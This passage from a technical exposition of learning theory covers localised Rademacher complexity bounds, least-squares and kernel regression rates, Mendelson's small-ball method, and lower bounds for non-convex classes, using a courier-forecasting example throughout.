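The shape of $\psi$ determines the rate. For classes of VC type, Koltchinskii's bound on the fixed point is of order $(V/n)\log(n/V)$, where $V$ plays the role of a dimension. Richer classes can have a local complexity of order $r^{(1-\rho)/2}/\sqrt n$, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 and is larger for richer classes. The fixed point is then of order $n^{-1/(1+\rho)}$, which lies between $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt n$.

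Koltchinskii turns the loop into a proof by working directly with near-best sets. Let $F(\delta)$ contain the members with excess risk at most $\delta$. Let $D(\delta)$ be the largest distance between two of them, and $\phi_n(\delta)$ the expected size of the largest deviation $|(P_n-P)(\ell_f-\ell_h)|$ over pairs $f, h$ in the set. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, no such deviation exceeds

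$$U_n(\delta) = K\Big(\phi_n(\delta) + D(\delta)\sqrt{t/n} + t/n\Big)$$

for a constant $K$. Start from $\delta = 1$, which includes the whole class. Both $\hat f$ and $f^*$ belong to $F(\delta)$, so the excess risk of $\hat f$ is at most $U_n(\delta)$. That places $\hat f$ in the smaller set $F(U_n(\delta))$, and the argument starts again.

Each pass can fail with probability $e^{-t}$, so four passes at $t = 3$ guarantee the result with a probability of only 80%. Raising $t$ to 4.4 restores 95%. Koltchinskii and Panchenko earlier used this iteration in *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning*, for problems in which some member of the class makes no errors. They showed that about $\log_2\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ passes are enough, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the confidence term. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is four passes.

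Koltchinskii's version replaces the variance condition with the requirement that $D(\delta)$ shrink to zero as $\delta$ does. The speed of shrinking affects the rate, but for classes of finite VC dimension, among others, any speed gives an excess risk of $o(n^{-1/2})$, the rate that Hanneke and Xu later found to be universal for infinite classes of this kind. If two different members of the class tie for the lowest risk, $D(\delta)$ never falls below the distance between them, so the bound stays at order $1/\sqrt n$ or above.

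### Doing it in one pass

Bartlett and colleagues avoid the repeated passes by applying Theorem 2.1 once, to a rescaled class. Let $T(g)$ be an upper bound on the variance of $g$ that satisfies $T(g) \le B\,Pg$. They fix a radius $r$ and leave every loss difference with $T(g) \le r$ unchanged. They sort the others into shells, with $T(g)$ between $r$ and $4r$, between $4r$ and $16r$, and so on, which is called *peeling*. They then divide each function in the $k$-th shell by $4^k$, which is called *reweighting*. A function in that shell has variance at most $4^kr$, and the division reduces its variance by a factor of $16^k$, so every rescaled function has variance at most $r$.

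Let $V$ be the largest amount by which a mean exceeds its sample average in the rescaled class, and suppose that $V \le r/(4BK)$ for some number $K > 1$. Could ERM's loss difference $g$ lie in the $k$-th shell? Undoing the division gives $Pg \le P_ng + 4^kV$. In that shell $4^kr$ is less than $4T(g)$, and hence less than $4B\,Pg$, so $4^kV$ is less than $Pg/K$. Rearranging gives

$$\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)Pg < P_ng \le 0.$$

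A function outside the radius $r$ has an excess risk $Pg$ of at least $T(g)/B$, which is positive. So ERM's loss difference cannot lie in any shell and must lie within the radius, where the excess risk is at most $V$. Distant members can have large deviations, but ERM can select one only if its deviation is at least as large as its excess risk, which is also large.

How small $r$ can be depends on the Rademacher complexity of the rescaled class. Members within the radius contribute at most $\psi(r)/B$. The $k$-th shell contributes at most $4^{-k}\psi(4^kr)/B$, which is at most $2^{-k}\psi(r)/B$ because $\psi$ is sub-root, so the shells together add at most another $\psi(r)/B$. The total is therefore at most of order $\psi(r)/B$. Since $\psi(r) \le \sqrt{rr^*}$ for $r \ge r^*$, the requirement on $V$ holds once $r$ is a large enough multiple of $r^*$ plus a confidence term of order $1/n$.

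A second route replaces the shells with the *star-hull*, which contains every function $\lambda g$ with $g$ in the class and $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Multiplying each distant $g$ by $r/T(g)$ moves it into the part of the star-hull with $T \le r$, so the complexity of that one set accounts for both near and distant members. The local complexity of a star-hull is also always sub-root. If a function correlates best with the signs at a radius $r_2$, multiplying it by $\sqrt{r_1/r_2}$ gives a function that is available at the smaller radius $r_1$, so the complexity falls no faster than $\sqrt{r}$ as $r$ decreases. Including the shrunken copies usually enlarges the class only moderately.

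### The theorem and its constants

Theorem 3.3 covers any class $G$ of functions with values in $[a,b]$ for which $\mathrm{Var}(g) \le T(g) \le B\,Pg$. Let $\psi$ be a sub-root function with fixed point $r^*$ that satisfies $\psi(r) \ge B\,R_n\{g\in G: T(g)\le r\}$ for all $r \ge r^*$. For any $K > 1$ and $x > 0$, with probability at least $1-e^{-x}$, every $g$ in $G$ satisfies

$$Pg \le \frac{K}{K-1}P_ng + \frac{704K}{B}\,r^* + \frac{x\,(11(b-a)+26BK)}{n}.$$

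If $\psi$ also bounds the local complexity of the star-hull and $T(\lambda g) \le \lambda^2T(g)$, the constants 704 and 26 drop to 6 and 5.

Corollary 5.3 applies the theorem to loss differences. For ERM the sample average $P_ng$ is at most zero, so the first term drops out however large $K/(K-1)$ is. That allows $K$ to be barely above 1, which turns 704 into 705 and 26 into 27. Under the three conditions on the loss and the class, with probability at least $1-e^{-x}$,

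$$P\ell_{\hat f}-P\ell_{f^*} \le \frac{705}{B}\,r^* + \frac{(11L+27B)\,x}{n},$$

where $r^*$ is the fixed point of a sub-root function $\psi(r) \ge BL\,R_n\{f\in F: L^2P(f-f^*)^2\le r\}$. In this result the local complexity is the only measure of the size of the class.

With the constants included, the example with $d = 10$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $B = L = 1$ has a fixed point of 0.001, so the first term of the bound is 0.705, and the second adds 0.011 at 95% confidence. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so the excess risk cannot exceed 1, and a bound of about 0.7 guarantees almost nothing. The classical bound on the expected excess risk, $2\sqrt{d/n}$, is 0.063 at the same sample size. Leaving confidence terms aside, the localised bound becomes smaller than the classical one only at about 1.2 million records. The corollary therefore establishes the $1/n$ rate but gives no useful estimate of the sample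 size at which that rate begins.

The constant 705 is mostly an artefact of the proof. Moving from deviations to Rademacher complexity introduces a factor of 2. The paper bounds the peeling sum by $5\psi(r)/B$, which is looser than the $2\psi(r)/B$ above, and Talagrand's inequality adds a factor of 1.1. The product of these factors is $2 \times 5 \times 1.1 = 11$. Solving for $r$ squares this product and multiplies the result by the shell ratio of 4, which gives 484. A cross term with the confidence level adds about 220 more. With 2 in place of 5, the same steps give about 165.

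Bartlett and colleagues see no reason to think their constants are optimal. They remark that the constant 705 would be 7 if the star-hull part of the theorem applied directly, but it does not because the loss class is not star-shaped. With a constant of 7, the bound in the example would be about 0.007, and it would cross the classical bound at roughly 120 records, where both bounds are still above one half.

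### Distant members in the fixed point

The sub-root requirement brings the global size of the class back in. Suppose $T$ never exceeds 1, and let $R$ be the Rademacher complexity of all the loss differences. Then $\psi(1) \ge BR$. Since $\psi(r)/\sqrt r$ never increases, $\psi(r^*)$ is at least $\sqrt{r^*}\,BR$, and because $\psi(r^*) = r^*$ it follows that

$$r^* \ge (BR)^2.$$

So the theorem can replace the global complexity with its square but can't remove it. In the ten-dimensional example, $R$ is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ and its square is of order $d/n$, so the bound is not loose. It becomes loose when the class is much richer far from $f^*$ than close to it.

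A finite class with a gap is the extreme case, since no other function in the class is close to $f^*$. With a million forecasting programs, a gap of 0.05 and 40,000 records, Massart's lemma allows $R$ to be as large as about 0.026. Since $B$ is 20, $r^*$ can be 0.28 and $r^*/B$ about 0.014, before any constant factor. At the same sample size, the direct argument for finite classes bounds the expected excess risk by less than $10^{-15}$.

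The waste comes from the sub-root bound, not from the reweighting. A distant function with $T(g) = 1$ is multiplied by $r$ in the reweighted class, but by the much larger factor $\sqrt r$ in the star-hull at radius $r$. Koltchinskii's main theorem does not require a sub-root bound. It uses the smallest $\delta$ such that, at every level $\sigma \ge \delta$ on a geometric grid, a version of $U_n(\sigma)$ is at most a fixed fraction of $\sigma$, a little under one half.

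For the forecasting programs, $F(\sigma)$ contains only $f^*$ when $\sigma$ is below the gap, so the requirement there is that $\sigma$ be at least of order $t/n$. The million programs matter only at levels above the gap, where the requirement amounts to $n$ being at least a constant times $(\log M + t)/\Delta^2$. This is the same form of burn-in as in the direct argument. Once $n$ is that large, the bound falls below the gap as soon as $t/n$ does, and ERM must then have picked $f^*$.

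### Earlier work, and whether the bound is tight

Most of the ingredients of the argument predate 2005. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used reweighting for nonnegative functions, and statisticians such as Sara van de Geer knew that fluctuations near the best member of the class, not over the whole class, determine the rate. Koltchinskii and Panchenko introduced local Rademacher complexities, which are computable from the data, but they assumed that some member of the class makes no errors.

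Massart handled the noisy case with loss differences, the variance condition and a fixed point, and obtained a bound of the form $c\,(r^* + x/n)$. Its complexity term depends on the unknown distribution, and in his examples he bounded it using prior knowledge about the whole class. Mendelson had introduced the star-hull in separate work on noise-free problems. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson combined these ideas, improved Massart's constants, and added the star-hull half of Theorem 3.3 and a version whose fixed point can be computed from the sample.

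None of these theorems comes with a lower bound that holds for every class and distribution. Bartlett and colleagues call Corollary 5.3 sharp only in the sense that, with minor changes, it recovers Massart's results, which in various settings match the best worst-case rate any method can achieve. For a given distribution, ERM can do far better than the fixed point suggests.

In *Empirical minimization*, Bartlett and Mendelson (2006) give an example in which ERM's excess risk is far below the fixed point. For each large enough $n$, they construct a class that satisfies the variance condition with constant 2. For every sample, some member with an excess risk of $1/4$ has the same losses as $f^*$ on every record. An argument that compares empirical and true excess risk across the whole class therefore cannot prove a bound below $1/4$, and the fixed point is also $1/4$. The class also contains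 members with an excess risk of only $1/n$, and for every sample one of them beats $f^*$ by the largest possible margin on every record. ERM therefore overfits badly, but its excess risk is only about $1/n$.

The same paper gives a nearly matching lower bound, which the fixed-point theorems lack. Among members of the class with excess risk exactly $r$, let $\xi_n(r)$ be the expected value of the largest amount by which empirical excess risk falls short of $r$. The lowest empirical excess risk at that level is then about $r - \xi_n(r)$. ERM minimises empirical risk, so its excess risk should be near the $r$ that maximises $\xi_n(r) - r$. *Local Complexities for Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bartlett, Mendelson and Philips, 2004) had already identified this maximiser as the correct error rate.

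In the 2006 version, for star-shaped classes that satisfy the variance condition, the excess risk of ERM lies with high probability between the smallest and largest levels that nearly attain the maximum, up to a $1/n$ term. The lower bound needs one further condition on the members of the class very close to $f^*$. The proof must compare how far the empirical excess risk can fall below the true excess risk at different levels, so it needs the sharp form of Talagrand's inequality, in which the factor multiplying the expectation can be arbitrarily close to 1.

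The example is artificial. The class changes with $n$, and it is defined on a set of at least $2(n^2+n)$ points so that no sample can cover much of it. Koltchinskii used fixed points in his own paper because it was not clear to him whether the phenomenon occurs in real statistical problems.

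## Linear and kernel regression

A fast rate needs fewer assumptions with squared error than with most losses. The variance condition usually restricts the distribution $P$, but for squared error it follows from bounded data and a convex hypothesis class. A class is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of two of its members. For example, the class of all linear functions of ten features is convex.

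### What convexity provides

Suppose the courier firm now predicts how many hours a parcel will take. Let $Y$ be the true time and $\xi = f^*(X) - Y$ the error of the best member. Expanding the squares gives

$$(f-Y)^2 - (f^*-Y)^2 = (f-f^*)^2 + 2\xi(f-f^*).$$

The mean of the last term cannot be negative. To see this, move a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from $f^*$ towards $f$. The function $f^* + \lambda(f-f^*)$ is a weighted average of two members, so it belongs to the class and its risk is at least that of $f^*$. Putting it in place of $f$ and taking expectations gives

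$$\lambda^2P(f-f^*)^2 + 2\lambda P[\xi(f-f^*)] \ge 0.$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ and letting $\lambda$ shrink to zero leaves $P[\xi(f-f^*)] \ge 0$. The excess risk of $f$ is therefore at least the mean squared distance between its predictions and those of $f^*$:

$$P(\ell_f-\ell_{f^*}) \ge P(f-f^*)^2.$$

This is the condition on predictions from the localisation argument, with $B = 1$, so the best member is unique. A class that is not convex can have more than one best member. For example, if the target averages one half and the class contains only the constants 0 and 1, the two have equal risk. Adding every constant between them makes 0.5 the only best member.

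We use boundedness to go from predictions to losses. The loss difference equals $(f-f^*)(f+f^*-2Y)$. If every prediction is within 1 of the target, the second factor is at most 2 in absolute value, so the variance condition holds with constant 4, whatever the distribution.

In a linear space we can also move from $f^*$ in the direction opposite to $f$. The mean of $\xi(f-f^*)$ must then be zero, so the excess risk equals $P(f-f^*)^2$.

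### The exact excess risk of least squares

Suppose the firm records a vector $X$ of $d$ features for each parcel and predicts $\langle w, X\rangle$, with no limit on the weights $w$. The loss is half the squared error, as in *On the Efficiency of ERM in Feature Learning* (El Hanchi, Maddison and Erdogdu, 2024). This halves every risk and simplifies the derivatives. Let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[XX^T]$ be the uncentred covariance matrix of the features, and let $\Sigma_n$ be the average of $XX^T$ over the sample. Assume that no feature is a linear combination of the others, so $\Sigma$ is invertible and the best weights $w^*$ are unique.

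The empirical risk $R_n$ is quadratic in $w$, so its gradient is $\nabla R_n(w) = \nabla R_n(w^*) + \Sigma_n(w-w^*)$. The gradient is zero at the ERM weights $\hat w$, which gives $\hat w - w^* = -\Sigma_n^{-1}\nabla R_n(w^*)$ whenever $\Sigma_n$ is invertible. The excess risk of any $w$ is $\frac12(w-w^*)^T\Sigma(w-w^*)$, so that of ERM is

$$R(\hat w)-R(w^*) = \tfrac12\big\|\Sigma^{1/2}\,\Sigma_n^{-1}\,\nabla R_n(w^*)\big\|^2, \qquad \nabla R_n(w^*) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_iX_i.$$

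The vectors $\xi_iX_i$ have mean zero, because $w^*$ minimises the risk. As $n$ grows, $\Sigma_n$ approaches $\Sigma$, and by the central limit theorem $\sqrt n$ times the average of these vectors approaches a Gaussian vector with covariance $G = \mathbb{E}[\xi^2XX^T]$. Together these give the limit law

$$n\,\big(R(\hat w)-R(w^*)\big) \to \tfrac12\|Z\|^2, \qquad Z \sim N\big(0,\ \Sigma^{-1/2}G\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\big).$$

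Suppose the noise has mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every parcel. Then $G = \sigma^2\Sigma$, the vector $Z$ has $d$ independent coordinates of variance $\sigma^2$, and the mean excess risk is about $\sigma^2d/(2n)$. With ten features, a noise standard deviation of one hour and 10,000 records, the mean excess risk is about 0.0005. In 95% of samples, the excess risk is below about 0.0009.

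If the noise varies with the features, the mean is $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2X^T\Sigma^{-1}X]/(2n)$ to leading order. This can be larger than the mean for constant-variance noise with the same average variance. For a single mean-zero Gaussian feature, and noise whose standard deviation is proportional to the size of the feature, it is three times as large.

The classical bound is useless here because the weights can be arbitrarily large, which makes the global Rademacher complexity of the class infinite. The limit law depends only on the number $d$ of directions in which the weights can move away from $w^*$ and on the noise in each direction.

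### The burn-in of least squares

The firm cannot tell from the limit law how many records it needs before the law is accurate. With too few records, the inverse of $\Sigma_n$ in the exact expression can cause problems. Suppose one feature marks parcels that travel by air, and only 1% do. With 100 records, there is a 37% chance that none of them went by air. $\Sigma_n$ is then singular, every coefficient for air freight fits the sample equally well, and ERM may return an arbitrarily wrong one. If $\Sigma_n$ is invertible but nearly singular, the inverse magnifies the noise in the poorly sampled directions.

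A finite-sample theorem has to exclude both cases. El Hanchi and Erdogdu (2023), in *Optimal Excess Risk Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimization on p-norm Linear Regression*, combine results of Roberto Oliveira and of Guillaume Lecué and Shahar Mendelson into one. Let $\kappa$ be the largest value of $\mathbb{E}\langle w,X\rangle^4/(\mathbb{E}\langle w,X\rangle^2)^2$ over all directions $w$. If the features have finite fourth moments, the target has finite variance and

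$$n \ge 196\,\kappa\,\big(d+2\log(4/\delta)\big),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the excess risk is at most $16\,\mathbb{E}[\xi^2X^T\Sigma^{-1}X]/(n\delta)$. Apart from the constant and the factor $1/\delta$, this matches the limit law.

Mean-zero Gaussian features have $\kappa = 3$, so ten features need about 11,000 records at 95% confidence. The air-freight feature alone makes $\kappa$ at least 100, which raises the requirement to about 368,000 records.

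The 2024 paper has a variant with 4 in place of 16 and a different burn-in, about 20,000 records for the same ten Gaussian features. In its proof, the sample average of $\langle v,X\rangle^2$ is at least half its expected value in every direction $v$, with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. Then replacing $\Sigma_n$ by $\Sigma$ in the exact expression lowers it by at most a factor of 4, so the excess risk is at most $2\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\nabla R_n(w^*)\|^2$. This squared norm has expected value $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2X^T\Sigma^{-1}X]/n$. By Markov's inequality, the squared norm exceeds $2/\delta$ times that value with probability at most $\delta/2$.

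How much of this burn-in is real? For features and noise well behaved enough, very little. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, considers targets that are a linear function plus noise, and shows that least squares then has the smallest possible worst-case expected risk for every distribution of the features. With half the squared error, his lower bound is $\sigma^2d/(2(n-d+1))$. For Gaussian features with mean zero and constant noise, the exact value is $\sigma^2d/(2(n-d-1))$. The table gives all three quantities for ten features, in units of $\sigma^2$:

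| Records | Limit law | Lower bound, any features | Gaussian features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.42 | 1.67 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0051 |

With Gaussian features, the limit law underestimates the excess risk by about 11% at 100 records, or ten per feature, while the theorem requires 11,000 records. A burn-in is still needed, since the excess risk in the top row of the table is twelve times what the limit law predicts.

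The factor $1/\delta$ is harder to dismiss. Under the limit law, with ten features and constant noise, the excess risk stays below $9.2\sigma^2/n$ in 95% of samples and below $14.8\sigma^2/n$ in 99.9%. The 2024 theorem's bounds at the same confidence levels are $800\sigma^2/n$ and $40{,}000\sigma^2/n$. El Hanchi and colleagues note that this dependence cannot be improved without further assumptions, since for a fixed $n$ there are distributions for which rare extreme records spoil the fit about as often as the bound allows. *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2016) concludes that ERM cannot combine high accuracy with high confidence when the data are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, and proposes a procedure to replace it.

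### Regression without bounded data

The localisation theorem of Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson does not cover even Gaussian noise, because it requires bounded functions. Where it applies, it also ignores the noise level. For features of length at most 1, and weights and targets of size at most $R$, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2023), in *Exploring Local Norms in Exp-concave Statistical Learning*, give an excess risk of order

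$$\frac{R^2\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n},$$

and credit local Rademacher arguments with earlier versions of this result. It avoids the extra $\log n$ that appears in bounds for general VC classes, and for some distributions no method that keeps to the class can beat $R^2d/n$. But if targets range up to 10 hours and the noise has a standard deviation of one hour, $R^2$ is 100 times $\sigma^2$.

Mendelson (2014), in *Learning without Concentration*, removed the boundedness assumption by splitting the empirical excess risk of $f$ into the two terms of the expansion above:

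$$P_n(\ell_f-\ell_{f^*}) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(f-f^*)^2(X_i) + \frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i(f-f^*)(X_i).$$

ERM can only choose an $f$ for which this sum is at most zero, so to rule out every $f$ far from $f^*$, it is enough to show that the quadratic term is not too small and the noise term is not too negative. The quadratic term needs no upper bound, so extreme values of $f-f^*$ are not a problem in that term.

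One of his examples shows the difference between two-sided and one-sided bounds. Suppose a variable has size 20 with probability 1/10,000 and size 1 otherwise, so its mean square is 1.04. About one in every hundred samples of 100 records contains a value of size 20, and the average square in such a sample is about 5. An argument that needs the average to be close to its mean on both sides fails on those samples. The regression argument still holds, because it uses only the fact that the average never falls below 1.

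Mendelson's *small-ball* condition requires positive constants $u$ and $q$ such that, for every difference $h$ between two members of the class, $|h(X)|$ is at least $u$ times its root-mean-square size with probability at least $q$. With $u = 1/2$, this probability is 0.62 for a Gaussian $h$ and at least $0.56/\kappa$ for any $h$ whose fourth moment is at most $\kappa$ times the square of its second. The proof counts the records on which $|h|$ is large instead of averaging $h^2$. Counts are bounded even when $h$ is not, so standard concentration inequalities apply.

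Two fixed points then bound the distance between ERM's choice and $f^*$, measured as the root-mean-square difference in their predictions. Up to constants, the first is the smallest $s$ at which the local Rademacher complexity is at most $s$. The second is the smallest $s$ at which the members within $s$ of $f^*$ have a correlation of at most $s^2$ with the randomly signed errors $\pm\xi_i$. If the class is closed and convex and satisfies the small-ball condition, then with high probability the distance is at most twice the larger fixed point.

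In linear regression, the first radius determines the burn-in and the second determines the rate. The local complexity at distance $s$ is at most $s\sqrt{d/n}$, which is below a fixed fraction of $s$ at every $s$ once $n$ exceeds a constant times $d$. The first fixed point is then zero and has no further effect. With constant noise, the correlation with the signed errors is about $\sigma s\sqrt{d/n}$, which equals $s^2$ at $s = \sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. Squaring this radius gives an excess risk of order $\sigma^2d/n$, with the noise level in place of $R^2$.

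Without noise, only the burn-in remains, and ERM recovers $w^*$ exactly once no other weights fit the sample. El Hanchi and Erdogdu bound the probability of failure by $\binom{n}{d-1}\rho^{\,n-d+1}$, where $\rho$ is the largest probability, over all nonzero $w$, that $\langle w,X\rangle = 0$. If the rarest pattern is air freight, which appears in 1% of records, then $\rho = 0.99$, and with ten features the bound guarantees recovery with 95% confidence from about 7,000 records. If $\rho = 0$, ten records are enough.

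Mendelson cites a theorem showing that no method that picks a member of the class can avoid this part of the error. For some target in the class, the method errs, with probability at least one half, by a quarter of the diameter of the set of members that agree with that target on the sample. *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* (2014) extends his approach to other convex losses. Losses that grow more slowly than the square, such as the Huber loss, limit the influence of outlying target values.

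The small-ball condition always holds in a finite-dimensional linear class with finite second moments, but its constants may depend on the dimension. The constants in Mendelson's bound get worse as $q$ shrinks, and $q$ is at most 0.01 for the air-freight feature.

### Kernel classes

A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs, for example two parcels. Kernel regression predicts with weighted sums of similarities to fixed inputs, and a norm limits how irregular these functions can be. The hypothesis class is the *unit ball*, the set of all functions with norm at most 1. It is convex, so the convexity argument applies, but it usually has infinitely many dimensions, which makes $d/n$ meaningless.

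The size of the unit ball depends on eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, which are determined by the kernel and the distribution $P$ of the inputs. For some functions $e_1, e_2, \dots$, orthonormal under $P$, the unit ball consists of all $f = \sum_i b_ie_i$ with $\sum_i b_i^2/\lambda_i \le 1$. It is therefore an ellipsoid that extends a distance $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ in the direction $e_i$.

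Now keep only the members with $Pf^2 = \sum_i b_i^2 \le r$. Adding the two constraints gives

$$\sum_i \frac{b_i^2}{\min(r,\lambda_i)} \le \sum_i b_i^2\Big(\frac1r+\frac1{\lambda_i}\Big) \le 2.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz step from the linear case then bounds the local Rademacher complexity by

$$\sqrt{\frac2n\sum_i\min(r,\lambda_i)}.$$

Each direction with $\lambda_i > r$ contributes $r$, as in a linear class, and every other direction contributes only $\lambda_i$. Bartlett and colleagues quote this bound and a lower bound that matches it up to a constant when $r \ge 1/n$ and $\lambda_1 \ge 1/n$. Centring the set at $f^*$ instead of at zero at most doubles the upper bound.

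Take $\lambda_i = 1/i^2$. About $1/\sqrt r$ eigenvalues exceed $r$, and together they contribute about $\sqrt r$. The rest also add up to about $\sqrt r$. The local complexity is therefore about $2r^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, and setting this equal to $r$ gives

$$r^* \approx 2^{4/3}n^{-2/3} \approx 2.5\,n^{-2/3}.$$

The bound on the global complexity of the unit ball uses every eigenvalue in full. The eigenvalues sum to $\pi^2/6$, so the bound is $\sqrt{\pi^2/(3n)}$, or about $1.8/\sqrt n$.

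| Records | Fixed point | Global complexity | Directions with $\lambda_i$ above the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0054 | 0.018 | about 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0018 | about 63 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00018 | about 292 |

With 10,000 records, an infinite-dimensional class thus has only about 14 directions in which it is as wide as the localised set, plus a tail of shorter ones. More records shrink the localised set, so directions that were too short to matter become long relative to it. In a linear class the number of directions stays at $d$, so the rate is $1/n$. For this kernel the number grows like $n^{1/3}$ and the fixed point falls like $n^{-2/3}$, so the size of the class near $f^*$ matters at every sample size.

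The rate depends on how quickly the eigenvalues decay. With $\lambda_i = i^{-4}$, the same calculation gives $n^{-4/5}$. With exponential decay, it gives $(\log n)/n$. For example, when $\lambda_i = e^{-i}$, the fixed point at 10,000 records is about 0.0014, close to the 0.001 for a ten-dimensional linear class. Very slow decay brings the rate back towards $1/\sqrt n$.

The proof constants matter more here than in the linear case, because $n^{-2/3}$ improves on $n^{-1/2}$ by a factor of only $n^{1/6}$. For $\lambda_i = 1/i^2$, with $B = L = 1$ and confidence terms left out, the localised bound, which has a factor of 705, becomes smaller than the classical one only at about $10^{16}$ records. If the factor were 7, this would happen at about 13,000 records.

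## Two nearly equal best members

Under squared error, any member of a convex class with nearly the lowest risk makes nearly the same predictions as the best member. This need not hold for a class of separate predictors, such as the courier's forecasting programs, because two programs can disagree often and still have almost equal risks. In the worst case, the excess risk of ERM then shrinks at the slow rate, even if the class has only two members.

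### A coin and two constants

A coin lands heads ($Y=1$) with probability $\frac12+\varepsilon$ and tails ($Y=0$) otherwise. The class contains only the constant predictions 0 and 1. Predicting 1 has risk $\frac12-\varepsilon$ and predicting 0 has risk $\frac12+\varepsilon$, so their risks differ by $2\varepsilon$. ERM returns whichever side came up more often in the sample.

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, 10,000 tosses give 5,500 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 50. ERM errs only if fewer than 5,000 heads come up, which has probability around $10^{-23}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$ the average is 5,050, one standard deviation above 5,000, and ERM errs 16% of the time. Each error costs 0.01, so the expected excess risk is about 0.0016. The table gives the expected excess risk for three fixed gaps, and for the gap that is worst at each sample size:

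| Records | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.01 | Gap 0.001 | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.0046 | 0.0005 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | below $10^{-24}$ | 0.0016 | 0.00046 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000,000 | below $10^{-2000}$ | below $10^{-25}$ | 0.00016 | 0.00017 |

Every fixed gap has a curve that eventually collapses. The last column uses a different coin in each row, with a gap of about $0.75/\sqrt n$, and it falls like $0.17/\sqrt n$. No single coin has that curve. An exact tie costs nothing, since both predictions are then best. (Several equally good feature maps raise a similar question in regression with features chosen from the data.)

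No rule for choosing between 0 and 1 has a better worst case than following the majority. For two coins with biases $\frac12+\varepsilon$ and $\frac12-\varepsilon$, it is the likelihood-ratio test, which minimises the sum of the two error probabilities, so any other rule errs at least as often as the majority rule does on one of the two coins.

The variance condition holds with $B$ equal to one over the gap, as it does for any finite class with a gap, and for a nearly fair coin $B$ cannot be much smaller. So $B$ is about 10 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 100 at $\varepsilon = 0.005$. The localised bound contains a term of order $B/n$. When the gap is $1/\sqrt n$, $B$ is about $\sqrt n$ and this term is of order $1/\sqrt n$, which is the slow rate.

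### Lower bounds for classes that are not convex

Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1998), in *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss*, stated a general version of this result for learners that must return a member of the class. If the closure of the class is not convex, such a learner needs at least order $\log(1/\delta)/\alpha^2$ records to bring the excess risk below $\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$. For convex classes of finite pseudodimension (a VC dimension for real-valued functions), order $(\log(1/\alpha)+\log(1/\delta))/\alpha$ records are enough.

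Mendelson and Williamson (2002), in *Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes*, found an error in the proof and showed that fast bounds hold on non-convex classes for "most" targets. These bounds depend on how far the target is from targets that have several best members in the class. Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (2008) then published a *Correction to "The Importance of Convexity in Learning With Squared Loss"*.

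Mendelson (2008), in *Lower Bounds for the Empirical Minimization Algorithm*, places the error in the step that infers from non-convexity that some target has several best members. His restatement assumes such a target instead. Suppose some bounded target has two best members with different losses. Then, for every learner that returns a member of the class and every large enough $n$, there is a bounded target on which the expected excess risk is at least $c/\sqrt n$. This second target may change with $n$, and the bound holds however small the class is.

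Mendelson's own theorem is about ERM and targets without noise, $Y = T(X)$. The class must be bounded and small enough to obey a uniform central limit theorem. Suppose that two members, $f^*$ and $h$, tie as best for $T$. Mendelson moves the target slightly towards one of them:

$$T_\lambda = (1-\lambda)T + \lambda f^*, \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt n}.$$

For squared error, expanding the squares gives the excess risk of any member $f$ under the new target as

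$$(1-\lambda)\,\big(\text{excess risk of } f \text{ under } T\big) + \lambda\,P(f-f^*)^2.$$

Neither term is negative, and the second is positive unless $f$ and $f^*$ agree, so $f^*$ is now the only best member. The rest of the proof shows that ERM often fails to select it.

The excess risk of $h$ is $\lambda P(h-f^*)^2$, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The standard deviation of the loss difference between $h$ and $f^*$ does not shrink with $\lambda$, so the sample average of that difference also fluctuates by order $1/\sqrt n$. If $c$ is small enough, then with probability at least $1/4$ the empirical risk of $h$ is lower than that of $f^*$ by at least $a/\sqrt n$, for some constant $a>0$.

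Localisation here helps to prove a lower bound on excess risk instead of an upper bound. Members with excess risk at most $r$ lie within a squared distance $r/\lambda$ of $f^*$, which is $\eta/c$ for $r = \eta/\sqrt n$. When $\eta$ is small, fluctuations over this neighbourhood are small, and with probability at least $5/6$ none of its members beats $f^*$ in empirical risk by more than $a/(2\sqrt n)$. This event and the earlier one, which has probability at least $1/4$, occur together with probability at least $1/4 - 1/6 = 1/12$, and ERM then returns a member with excess risk above $\eta/\sqrt n$.

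The numbers from the coin example can also arise without noise. Let $T$ be 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, and let the class again contain the constants 0 and 1. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the new target takes the values 1 and 0.01, and ERM returns the wrong constant for 16% of samples, with an excess risk of 0.01 each time.

For each fixed $\lambda$ the rate is fast if the class is small, and Mendelson quotes a companion result that gives the constant. If the line from $f^*$ through the target first reaches a target with several best members at $s$ times the original target's distance from $f^*$, then $B$ is at most a constant times $s/(s-1)$. In the example, that point is only about 1% further from $f^*$ than the original target, so $s/(s-1) = 100$.

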